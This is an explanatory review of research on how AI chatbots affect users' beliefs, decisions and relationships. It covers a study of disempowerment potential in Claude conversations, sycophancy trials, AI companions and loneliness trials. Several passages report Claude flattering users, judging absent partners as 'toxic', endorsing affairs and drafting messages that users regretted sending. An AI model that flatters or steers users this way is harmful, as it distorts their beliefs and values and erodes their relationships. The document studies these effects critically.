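Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, tried to define this kind of harm and looked for it in real conversations. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and their co-authors worked at the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group. They consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person's beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values.

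One example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her into putting economic needs first, although she cares more about the forest. Or, to save time, she might ask it to write her public comment and then send one that doesn't express her view.

By this definition, deferring to someone is not harmful in itself. Children defer to their parents, and patients to their doctors. Losing a skill isn't necessarily harmful either. A sailor with GPS who forgets how to navigate by the stars can still see the world accurately and do what matters to him.

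The study's rating instructions include a useful test for telling deference from distortion. An AI that recommends a job because the user has said he values stability is applying his values. But if it recommends the job for its higher pay, and he has never said that pay comes first, it has added a value of its own.

But a transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They compare this to a doctor's power over a patient. The doctor knows more and controls the prescriptions, and so could cause harm, but whether the patient is worse off depends on what the doctor does.

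### Rating 1.5 million conversations

The researchers took a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, between 12 and 19 December 2025. They used Clio, a tool that lets researchers study conversations without reading them. A small model discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233, or about 7%. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each one as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales and described what the user and the AI had done. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group for the researchers.

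Three of the scales cover the potential for distortion:

- **Reality distortion potential** is mild if the AI lets a minor error pass and severe if it confirms a delusion or makes up information.
- **Value judgment distortion potential** is mild if the user occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on a moral question. It is moderate if the AI becomes the judge of right and wrong, and severe if the user systematically leaves moral judgments to it.
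- **Action distortion potential** is mild if the user asks whether to send a message now or later, and severe if they hand over many decisions in different parts of their life.

The other four scales cover "amplifying factors", which might make distortion more likely but don't distort anything by themselves. They are vulnerability (such as being in a crisis), attachment, reliance on the AI to get through the day, and authority projection, which means placing the AI's judgment above one's own. In severe cases of authority projection, the user treats the AI as a master, a parent or a god.

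Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its summary of the study:

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 330 |
| Attachment | 1 in 150 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,200 |
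| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

The rates depend heavily on the subject. About 8% of Claude conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% of those about health, had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion. The rate was below 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations.

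Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for each kind of distortion in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. For a hypothetical chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, their rates imply that about 76,000 would have severe potential for reality distortion, 48,000 for value judgment distortion and 17,000 for action distortion. The daily total would be between about 76,000 and 141,000, depending on how much the groups overlap. These are conversations rather than people, and one troubled user may have many in a week.

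The scales also differ in how closely they measure harm. The rating for reality distortion depends mainly on whether the AI endorsed something false or unfounded, while the other two depend largely on how much the user handed over. A user who asks Claude about every decision could therefore receive a severe rating for action distortion whether the advice is excellent or terrible. Those two scales partly measure deference, which can be harmless under the study's own definition.

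### Permission, verdicts and scripts

Some users addressed Claude with titles such as "Master" or "Daddy" and asked its permission to eat, sleep or spend money. Others used no titles but wrote that they couldn't manage alone, and asked whether to shower or eat first. These may not be anyone's exact words, because the summaries use illustrative phrases to protect privacy.

Only 539 conversations showed moderate or severe authority projection. Most often, the user treated Claude as an expert or mentor. In the next most common pattern, which the model had flagged by mistake, users made the AI call *them* "Master", the reverse of what the researchers were looking for. Some of the rest was role-play. Games of master and servant use extreme language from the start, which may be why this is the only scale on which severe cases outnumber moderate ones.

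People can also put an AI above themselves without giving it a title. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, the ethnographic study of 51 daily users, found that people with little confidence in their own judgment often deferred more to AI. One of them, Lila, kept asking ChatGPT to revise her work emails, then scolded herself for wasting time. She said she believed whatever it produced was "so much better than what I can do".

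In conversations about relationships, Claude sometimes judged the character of people it knew only from the user's account. It labelled partners "toxic", "narcissistic" or "abusive" and told users to leave or block them, without asking what the users wanted from a relationship. In one group of conversations, it described the spouses of people having affairs as "emotionally dead" and the affairs as "choosing authenticity". The model that rated these conversations also had only the user's side of the story. Some of the partners may really have been abusive, and a person in danger may need a plain answer.

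Claude also wrote complete messages for users to send. In one group of conversations, it wrote romantic texts, including emojis, and told users to wait three or four hours before sending them. The users sent the texts with few or no changes and came back for the next one. In about 50 conversations, people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Many regretted it immediately, writing things like "it wasn't me" and wishing they had listened to their intuition.

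Of the study's findings, these regretted messages come closest to the harm of acting against one's own values. But people also regret messages that are badly received. If the other person had replied warmly, the sender might never have felt that the words were someone else's.

Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had taken a distorted action appeared in 0.018%. The researchers found no conversation in which a user's value judgments had visibly changed in this way. This result bears most directly on the claim about priorities, but it is weak evidence that such changes don't happen, because a change was counted only if the user noticed it and mentioned it in the same conversation. The researchers also found no real example of such a change on which to test their detection method.

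In most of these exchanges, people asked Claude what to do, or whether they were wrong, and accepted the answer without being pushed. The young adults whom Wan and Hwang interviewed were more selective. They were happy to let an AI write to a boss or tutor, but seldom let it write to people close to them. They also said the AI steered them towards making peace, and a few suspected that this hid deeper problems in the relationship. Similar AIs can evidently encourage one person to reconcile and another to block their partner, perhaps because they build on whatever the user brings to the conversation.

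### Why users liked these conversations

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues applied their scales to more than 500,000 conversations rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential were more likely than average to get a thumbs up, for all three kinds of distortion.

The researchers offer two readings. People may enjoy something in the moment that does not serve them in the long run, such as a third drink. Training an AI on such ratings could then make the problem worse, as it does with flattery. Or people may have a robust desire to let someone else decide. If so, an AI that keeps sending them back to their own values would be ignoring their wish not to decide, which is itself one of those values.

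Users who seemed to have acted against their own values on an AI's advice rated those conversations below average, which appears to favour the first reading. But the researchers identified these cases partly by looking for expressions of regret, so low ratings were almost guaranteed. Users can also regret following one piece of advice and still want the AI to advise them. Those who had adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. A better test would be to ask people some weeks later whether they still want the AI to make such decisions for them.

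Sharma and colleagues also checked whether Anthropic's training would reward this behaviour. They invented 360 conversations likely to draw a disempowering reply and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. A rating model chose among them. The replies it chose were disempowering about as often as the replies overall, which suggests that training with that rating model would neither strongly encourage the behaviour nor eliminate it.

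### How far to trust the numbers

Severe cases are so rare that even a low error rate could greatly change the measured rates. Claude Opus 4.5 rated about 1,140 conversations as having severe potential for reality distortion. If it wrongly gave that rating to just 1 in 190 of the conversations that passed the first filter, half of the 1,140 would be errors. The researchers compared its ratings with one person's on 50 conversations. The ratings matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. That is respectable agreement on a subjective question, but 50 conversations are too few to detect an error rate of 1 in 190. The first filter also missed cases, removing about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential in a separate test.

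Conversations with more attachment, reliance, vulnerability or authority projection generally had more disempowerment potential. Attachment and authority projection had the strongest links with signs that distortion had actually happened. But the same model rated both these amplifying factors and the distortion, so part of the link could come from the model finding a conversation troubling overall and rating it higher on every scale. Longer conversations also give both more opportunity to appear. The link is therefore weak evidence that becoming attached to an AI makes a person easier to sway.

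The researchers also rated each conversation in isolation, so they could not see whether a user came back every night for a year or what happened afterwards. Angela, another participant in the ethnographic study, called her chatbot her "advisor" and "big sister" and talked to it about her health, grief and love life. She credits it with helping her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. Her chats might well count as severe action distortion potential on the researchers' scales, but she believes they transformed her life. She could be mistaken, and a transcript would not show whether she is.

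The data come only from Claude, and other chatbots behave differently and attract different users. Among the conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe potential became more common during 2025, especially from around June. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the increase was gradual, and a new model would probably have caused a sudden jump. People also began to discuss sensitive subjects more, though the rates rose within those subjects too. Users may have become more willing to confide in an AI. Or, as the models made fewer plain errors, people may have had less reason to rate ordinary conversations, which would make troubling ones a larger share of the sample. The researchers could not separate these explanations.

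Outsiders can't repeat the analysis on the same conversations, but Sharma and colleagues published their rating instructions so that others can apply them to different chatbots. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) compares the study's categories with the aims of a course in using AI. The aims matched the three kinds of distortion fairly well but matched attachment and dependence less well, because the course dealt with mistakes people make with AI rather than their feelings about it.

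Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) is the nearest thing to a follow-up, though it measured flattery instead of disempowerment. In about 6% of conversations sampled from March and April 2026, users asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these, and in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users argued with its advice and 9% when they didn't. A user who keeps arguing may therefore get their own opinion back, presented as independent advice. Anthropic acknowledges that the transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

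### Measuring values before and after

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tracked the values of 200 American adults over three rounds. In each round, participants read about a real person's dilemma, wrote advice to that person and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. In the second round, some first talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The others read a fixed list of considerations the researchers had compiled from the same three AIs. The chatbots had instructions to help people think without recommending a decision or promoting any value.

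The questionnaire separates values with a personal focus, such as success and independence, from those with a social focus, such as tradition and concern for others. Someone who is offered a better job in another city but whose partner wants to stay has to weigh one kind against the other. People who talked with a chatbot shifted towards the personal values, compared with people who only read the list. The effect was small to medium (d of 0.37 to 0.51, depending on the chatbot), mainly because they gave more weight to their own advancement. By the third round, which involved no AI, the effect had almost disappeared.

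A chatbot can briefly shift what people consider important even when it isn't trying to. Rahman and colleagues note that a conversation can seem balanced while spending more time on one side of a question. They also cite research showing that chatbots lean towards the values of rich Western countries. Maggie, a Chinese teacher interviewed by Wan and Hwang, had noticed something like this. She found ChatGPT more direct than the people around her and said it encouraged her to say what she wanted, which she thought reduced misunderstandings. A user can therefore welcome a shift towards personal focus.

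The participants were advising strangers, and they might have held to their values more firmly when making decisions about their own lives. Both groups also saw material written by an AI, so the experiment measured what a conversation adds to reading, not the full effect of using AI. Nobody has shown whether such shifts fade as quickly in someone who has a similar conversation every evening.

The effects of deliberate persuasion can last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which a chatbot told to change people's moral judgments did so in five minutes, and the change lasted two weeks. Neutral chats had no effect. But a person can change their judgment on one moral question without changing their broader priorities.

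People also act on an AI's advice. Akbulut and colleagues cite a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice about their health, careers and relationships after talking with it for 20 minutes. They also cite an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice if the AI justified it badly. People therefore seem to defer sensibly more than they obey blindly. But judging advice by the reasons given for it offers less protection to a man asking about his marriage, because an AI that has heard only his side can still give him well-argued reasons to leave.

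## Do other people come to seem less satisfying?

A man who asks an AI about his marriage might never follow its advice and still come to enjoy his wife's company less. Each evening the AI understands his point at once and asks to hear more. When he tells his wife the same story over dinner, she mixes up two of his colleagues, thinks he was a bit rude himself, and gets up to check the oven. He would have enjoyed that conversation a year ago, but now he might find it disappointing compared with talking to the AI.

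How much someone enjoys a conversation depends partly on what they expected from it. As a rough formula:

satisfaction = understanding received − understanding expected

If months of talking with a chatbot raise a man's expectations of a listener, he becomes less satisfied with his wife even if she listens as well as before and he spends as much time with her. This is separate from displacement, in which time or attention goes to the AI instead of to other people.

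The mechanism works only if people see a chatbot as comparable to a friend. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, applied more than 50 years of research on close relationships to this comparison and found that interactions with chatbots share some features with those relationships. People and chatbots can influence each other and talk often about many subjects, and chatbots can respond in ways that people find supportive. But Ibrahim and colleagues point out that understanding between people takes effort, because one person has to make time to listen and the other has to risk opening up. An AI provides the feeling of being understood without that effort.

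*The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), an interview study of people in romantic relationships with an AI, describes the AI as a "perfect" benchmark that no human partner can keep meeting. Blaked and some of the teenagers on Reddit made similar comparisons. But people who choose an AI partner may already have been disappointed by human ones. The comparison could also favour people, since an hour of a busy friend's attention may mean more to someone who knows a chatbot would give anyone the same attention.

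### What people want from friends

Ibrahim and colleagues tested the idea in five studies with 3,075 American adults between January and April 2026. They preregistered all five, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance, which makes it harder to select the most favorable results afterwards. Every chatbot was the same 2024 version of GPT-4o with different instructions. The sycophantic AI actively agreed with people's views and reasoning. The neutral AI offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, and a second step removed any remaining praise or agreement from its replies.

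In the first study, 228 people described a personal situation they wanted advice on. Some rated how important four kinds of support would be in a conversation with someone close to them, and others rated the same four for a conversation with an AI. In the second, 391 people discussed their situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral AI, then rated the support it gave them.

| Kind of support | How much more people want it from humans than from AI (d) | How much more the sycophantic AI gave than the neutral one (d) |
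|---|---|---|
| Emotional (understanding and care) | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem (validation, recognition of strengths) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty about what to do next | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Information and new perspectives | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.07 (not significant) |

Care and recognition are the main things people seek more from friends than from AI, and a flattering AI provides more of both than a less flattering one. However, the study of flattering AI compared only two chatbots, so it doesn't show that a flattering AI gives as much care as a friend.

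In the third study, 592 people named the friend, relative or partner they would normally go to with their problem. They discussed the problem with one of the two AIs, then predicted how a conversation with that person would go. People who had talked with the sycophantic AI expected to have to work harder to make that person understand them (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). Both effects were slightly larger for friends and relatives than for romantic partners.

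These effects are small, and the study measured only predictions about the conversations, not whether they took place or how they went. Still, a woman who expects her brother to be slow to understand, and who feels she has already covered the subject, has two reasons not to call him.

### Three weeks of agreement

To see whether such effects build up, Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. They randomly assigned people to the sycophantic AI, the neutral AI, a challenging AI that questioned their views, or no AI. Those in the AI groups were to have 12 conversations, each on a topic they chose from a list of 16. The researchers designed the topics around questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical agreement could do real harm. The AI kept no memory between conversations.

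The table compares people who had the sycophantic AI with those who had the neutral one.

| Outcome | Difference (d) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with social interactions | −0.20 | Yes |
| Leaning towards the AI over close people for advice | 0.19 | Yes |
| Time spent with other people | −0.03 | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 | No |
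| Rating oneself above specific people in one's life | 0.11 | No (p = 0.08) |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 | No |

The sycophantic group rated their social satisfaction 0.19 points lower on a 7-point scale (5.51 against 5.70), even though the two groups spent similar amounts of time with other people and felt about equally understood by them. Higher expectations of other people would produce this pattern. But satisfaction was one of many exploratory measures that the researchers recorded alongside their four main outcomes, so the result needs repeating.

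People in both groups still preferred to ask close friends and family for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the group using the sycophantic AI. The difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks. People also felt slightly more understood by the AI as the weeks passed, whereas that feeling declined in the steering-vector trial by Kirk and colleagues.

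Three weeks of flattery did not detectably make people think they were better than average or make them less willing to accept that they might be wrong, which counts against some of the other fears about it. Small effects remain possible. For self-ratings against the average person, the reported p-value of 0.263 implies a 95% confidence interval for d of roughly −0.05 to 0.17. The experiments by Rathje and colleagues did find that flattery raised such ratings, but in conversations about politics.

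Ibrahim and colleagues ran an additional study of 1,099 people to test whether the AI had turned people against their friends by taking their side. After one conversation about a conflict, people who talked to the sycophantic AI blamed the other person no more than those who talked to the neutral AI, and they were no worse at seeing the other person's point of view. This doesn't rule out resentment that builds up over twelve conversations. Cheng and colleagues did find that agreement made people less willing to apologise, but they compared it with criticism rather than a neutral response.

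### Does the standard really rise?

Ibrahim and colleagues looked for the cause of the lower satisfaction in the gap between two ratings:

gap = feeling understood by people − feeling understood by the AI

The gap averaged 0.56 points in the neutral group and 0.13 in the sycophantic group. Using mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, the researchers attributed 41% of the difference in satisfaction (0.079 of the 0.19 points) to the smaller gap. Feeling understood by the AI did not explain the difference by itself. The researchers conclude that satisfaction fell because the AI came so close to matching the people in participants' lives.

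This analysis is weaker evidence than the trial itself, because the researchers randomly assigned the AI's style but not the gap between how understood people felt by their friends and by the AI. Someone whose friends understand her well will probably be happy with her social life whether or not she has used a chatbot, and she will also tend to have a wide gap. That alone would link the gap to satisfaction. The sycophantic AI seems to have narrowed the gap mainly by making people feel more understood by it. The analysis multiplies these two links, so it could find mediation even if nobody compared the AI with their friends. The overall difference in satisfaction doesn't depend on this calculation.

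The advice itself is another possible cause. The sycophantic AI's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the other AIs' advice, and people who received it intended more strongly to act on it. Someone who takes such advice and refuses a friend a favour may well have a less pleasant evening with that friend afterwards. The researchers call the change "perceptual rather than behavioral" because people spent as much time with others as before. But the amount of time people spend together is a poor measure of how well it goes, and the researchers did not ask the friends about it.

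### Better than what?

The comparison with the neutral AI isolates the effect of agreement. Both groups talked to the same underlying model, equally often and about the same kinds of problem, so neither confiding in a machine nor being criticised can explain the lower satisfaction.

We can't tell from this comparison whether people would have been more satisfied if they had used no AI at all, because the neutral AI could also have changed how they saw their friends. After talking with a carefully balanced AI, people may appreciate a sympathetic friend more. Part of the 0.19-point difference could therefore be a rise in satisfaction in the neutral group rather than a fall in the sycophantic one. Few people use an AI that neutral, since producing it took an extra step to remove the praise.

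The group without an AI could have helped settle this, but its members filled in only the first and last questionnaires, and the researchers tracked social satisfaction in the weeks between. The main results include the share of this group who finished (90%), but no figures on how their relationships fared.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who used a companion chatbot with a control group. It found no significant overall effect on their social health, loneliness or relationships. People who thought of the chatbot as more human-like reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends. They also tended to want social connection more, so seeing the chatbot as human-like may not have caused those effects.

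Other trials, however, suggest that people may socialise less when they use AI. Fortune (2026) reports one in which a month of personal conversations with chatbots reduced the time people spent in person with friends and family. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks socialised more.

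### Choosing the flatterer

In the last of their five studies, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 participants each hold three short conversations about a personal situation, one with each of the sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs. Participants knew the AIs only as Models A, B and C and talked to them in random order. When asked which AI they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with about a third expected by chance.

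People who picked the flattering AI were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best. Compared with people who picked the challenging AI, they also found their choice easier to talk to. All three groups cited useful advice as a reason about equally often, and people who preferred the challenging AI were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. So people can prefer a flattering AI without mistaking flattery for good advice, perhaps just because they find it pleasant company.

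Each conversation lasted only three turns, so people chose based on first impressions. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people also found the warmer models much more engaging at first, but most of that advantage disappeared within a month. Even after only three turns, 45% of people chose one of the AIs that didn't flatter them.

### Intimacy with an AI and with a person

If a chatbot can set a standard that human partners fail to meet, we might expect people close to one to describe unusual intimacy. *The Imitation of Intimacy* (Masterson, Ye and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 150 people in the United States. Fifty had an intimate relationship with an AI, fifty had a human partner nearby and fifty had a long-distance human partner. The study included the long-distance group because those couples, like people with an AI partner, have to manage largely without physical presence.

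Everyone rated their relationship on a seven-point intimacy scale, which covered how well the partner responded to them and how much each side disclosed. The AI relationships averaged 5.70, the long-distance ones 6.16 and the in-person ones 6.18. Based on the paper's standard errors, the AI relationships scored about half a standard deviation below the other two groups. A randomly chosen person with an in-person partner would report more intimacy than a randomly chosen person with an AI partner about 65% of the time.

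Masterson and colleagues found no significant difference in satisfaction among the three groups after controlling for intimacy, age and loneliness, and they conclude that AI companions can be about as satisfying as human partners. But controlling for intimacy means comparing people who felt equally close to their partner or AI. The AI group felt less close, and closeness strongly predicted satisfaction in all three groups, so people in the AI group were probably somewhat less satisfied overall.

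The people with AI companions still described them in much the same words that others used for husbands and girlfriends. One said their companion made them feel "listened to and understood". But 27 of the 50 also wanted something physical from the relationship, such as a companion with a real body. People can also leave a disappointing chatbot more easily than a disappointing spouse, so a survey of existing AI relationships will mostly reach the ones that are going well.

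Each participant rated only one relationship, so the survey can't show whether closeness to an AI makes closeness to a person less satisfying. Researchers would need to study people who have both kinds of relationship to find out.

### A human partner and an AI one

*Secret Soulmates*, a 2026 report by the Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University and the Institute for Family Studies, draws on a survey of 2,431 US adults aged 18 to 30 who were seriously dating, engaged or married. Of these, 15% said they regularly interacted with a chatbot that simulates a committed romantic partner. This is surprisingly high, because only 7% of adults under 30 told Pew that they use chatbots for any kind of companionship. The two surveys probably differed in whom they reached or in how respondents understood the question.

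People who used an AI romantic companion reported poorer communication with their partners and, according to AfroTech, were 46% less likely than non-users to describe their relationship as stable. If 80% of non-users called their relationship stable, that would mean about 43% of users did, or about 68% if the 46% refers to odds, as such figures often do.

Brian Willoughby, a family researcher at Brigham Young University who worked on the report, told Deseret News (2026) that it isn't clear whether people in poor relationships turn to chatbots or chatbots make the relationships worse. Individual cases fit the first possibility at least as well as the second. One woman interviewed for *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) began by asking an AI for workout advice, went on to talk about her already unhappy marriage, and ended up in a romance with the AI, which may not have helped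 the marriage. Another woman left her AI partner when she began a relationship with a person, which suggests that the AI had been a substitute for a human partner.

People with both an AI partner and a human partner don't always see them as competitors. Five participants in that study had an AI relationship alongside a human one. In *The AI Amplifier Effect*, one person got more companionship from their human partner but felt love from the AI. Others thought having both would be disloyal, including one who worried about disrespecting the AI. Some participants found it easier to imagine an AI replacing their friends than replacing their romantic partner. This fits tentative evidence from Ibrahim and colleagues that flattery affects expectations of friends and relatives more than expectations of partners.

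Hiding an AI companion from a human partner, the secrecy referred to in the title of *Secret Soulmates*, is hard to measure. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analysed 1,506 posts from a Reddit community for people with AI companions. In 4.1% of the posts, the writer had a human partner who knew about the AI, and in 0.7%, the writer had a partner who did not know. Another 1.1% described replacing human relationships with an AI. But 72.1% came from people who were single or mentioned no partner, and this group may include people who left out a partner because they were hiding the AI from them.

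An AI relationship may also discourage people from looking for a human partner. The 16 young adults in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* said that theirs had made them less interested in romance with people, but had also taught them new social skills and improved their well-being. The study had no comparison group, so it can't establish that the AI relationships caused these changes, but it shows that someone can feel more socially skilled while losing interest in dating.

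### Asking an AI about a quarrel

Many more people consult an AI about their partner than date an AI, and its effect may depend on who is in the conversation. In *Scaffolded Vulnerability* (2026), couples used a chatbot together, which asked both partners questions and encouraged them to open up to each other. Participants said it helped them put their feelings into words and steered them towards acknowledging each other's feelings instead of arguing over who was right. Some thought it could serve as a "sanity check" when a dispute threatened to escalate. These are participants' impressions of a chatbot built for this purpose, but it had an advantage over one that a single partner consults in private, because both partners could give their side.

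The young adults interviewed by Wan and Hwang mostly asked for advice alone. Half said the AI really helped them manage their relationships. Most of the others saw little effect but wanted to keep using it. Carina didn't think it changed her relationships much, but said it made her "less harsh". Lisa said it at least hadn't made things worse.

Nobody interviewed the parents and partners, who might have noticed more or less of a change. Schaetzle and Buxmann (2026) conclude in *GenAI As A Romantic Relationship Advisor* that AI can complement human counselling but not replace it, and they recommend designs that encourage users to talk with their partner.

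### Couples who fall out over a chatbot

Therapists and journalists describe worse outcomes than most of these studies do, but their accounts are anecdotal. *A párkapcsolatokban és a magyar pszichológiai rendelőkben is komoly kríziseket okozhat* (Szabó, 2026) describes conflicts that Hungarian couples therapists have seen in their own practices. Some clients let ChatGPT write their break-up message, some ask it to confirm that they are right in an argument, and some fall in love with it. *The New Relationship Minefield* (Haupt, 2026) reports that people are reading their partners' AI chats and finding painful secrets there, as they might in a private diary.

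The most alarming accounts are of break-ups. A press report excerpted by Information for Practice (2025) describes couples who split up after one partner became fixated on a chatbot that made increasingly radical suggestions about the relationship. Such cases may be real but rare. Reporters look for couples whose relationships have collapsed, and some of those relationships would have ended anyway.

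In a milder case that shows how the trouble can start, a reporter for Michigan Public's *He said, she said, it said* (2025) tried using ChatGPT as a couples counsellor. The reporter told the chatbot it lacked balance, and the reporter's partner, David, objected to how it had described the two of them: "Why do you get 'clear communication'?" The family therapist Faith Drew called this triangulation, in which a couple eases tension by bringing in a third person, such as a friend or a parent. Unlike a chatbot, a friend usually knows both partners and may have to face the other one later.

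In *It's like my husband has got himself an AI therapist* (2026), a letter to The Irish Times, a woman writes that her husband says he now feels "fully heard". She thinks he loves being told he is right, and she feels "very judged by AI". A satisfaction questionnaire given to the husband might show little or no decline, because the unhappy person is his wife, who never used the chatbot. The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues would not have included her.

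## Does heavy use make people lonelier, or do lonely people use it more?

Suppose a man talks with a chatbot for two hours most nights and feels lonely. The chatbot could be the cause if it displaced time he used to spend at choir or on the phone with his sister. Or he may have become lonely first, when the choir folded, and turned to the chatbot to fill his evenings. Or a night job could explain both, by keeping him from his friends and leaving him awake at three in the morning with only a chatbot to talk to.

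In a survey, he would give the same answers in all three cases. All three explanations can also be true at once. A lonely night worker might turn to a chatbot, see even less of his friends as a result, and become lonelier.

The best way to test whether heavy use makes people lonelier would be to randomly assign a few thousand people to talk with a companion AI for hours a day and a few thousand others to go without it, then compare their loneliness a year later. Nobody has done this. Researchers have instead had people use a chatbot briefly each day, taken AI away from people who already use it, and surveyed the same people several times.

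The second explanation is harder to test because researchers can't randomly make people lonely for a year, though they can try to make them feel lonely for a few minutes. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, the psychologists Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano cite an experiment in which people who had just been told they were the type to end up alone saw more of a mind in AI agents. That result doesn't show that loneliness leads people to use AI more.

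### People who chose to talk more

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. For four weeks, 981 people talked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and one of three kinds of conversation. Some people could talk about anything. Others got a personal prompt each day, such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for, or an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology.

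According to the latest version of the paper, the assigned conditions made no significant difference to loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use of the chatbot. But people who chose to use it more ended the month lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on the chatbot, whichever condition they were in.

The first version, from March 2025, reported small differences between conditions, such as slightly less loneliness with voice than with text. That analysis compared people who had spent equal time with the chatbot, but the voice versions had led people to talk longer (5.6 and 6.2 minutes a day on average, versus 4.4 for text). It therefore matched people who typed for six minutes a day, who were keener than most of the text group, with typical members of the voice groups. This partly undoes the randomization, so the later result is safer to rely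 on.

Participants chose how long to talk, so the finding about heavier users doesn't show that heavy use made them lonelier. The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but that can't account for later events, such as a breakup in the second week that left someone lonelier and with more free time to talk to the AI.

Use in this trial was also fairly light, even among the heavier users. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28. Guingrich and Graziano point out that the links between use and both loneliness and socialising were small.

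Across all participants, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks, after adjusting for how long people talked to the chatbot. Everyone had a chatbot, so the cause could be the chatbot, the season or the holidays.

### Adding a chatbot to people's days

Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or, as a control, playing word games such as Wordle. One of the researchers checked screenshots to make sure that people did their task. 155 people finished the study.

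Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness or relationships, but the Replika group more strongly wanted company, support or someone to talk to at the moment they were asked. On a five-point scale, they averaged 1.95 after one week, compared with 1.46 for the word-game group. The gap was about the same after two weeks and was no longer significant after three. Talking with Replika may have reminded people that they like company, or left them wanting more than it gave. Either way, it did not seem to satisfy their wish for human contact.

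This trial was small, with fewer than 80 people in each group at the end. If the true effect on loneliness were 0.1 standard deviations, a trial of that size would detect it only about one time in ten. The participants also hadn't gone looking for a companion. Among those who answered a follow-up survey four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika group had kept using it, while 62% of the other group had kept playing word games.

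*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik) did find an effect in a far larger trial. Some French adults were asked to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI of their choice, while the rest carried on as usual. Those who had the conversations found them pleasant, but became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed in mood than the others. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) puts the number of participants at 12,365 and reports that the AI group also ate more meals alone and spent less time in person with friends and family.

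The trial's public registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, had listed meals alone and meetings with friends and relatives among the outcomes, so the researchers did not choose them afterwards because the results looked bad. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that talking to an AI may sometimes reinforce a grievance or prolong brooding, and leave a person slightly less inclined to ring someone or go out to dinner. The trial did not test this guess.

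This is the strongest evidence so far that personal conversations with an AI can make people lonelier, but it has two weaknesses. The control group had no daily task, so some of the effect could come from having to do something alone every day for a month. Guingrich and Graziano avoided this problem with the word games. Also, in a trial of this size, even a difference of 0.05 standard deviations would usually be statistically significant, so the result shows the direction of the effect much more clearly than its size.

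The trials by Fréget and colleagues and by Guingrich and Graziano don't really conflict, since an effect that shows up among 12,365 people could easily go undetected among 155. The French result also fits the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which a flattering AI lowered people's satisfaction with their social lives without reducing the time they spent with others. Both groups in that trial talked to an AI, so comparing them would not have revealed a loss of time common to both.

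### A chatbot or a stranger

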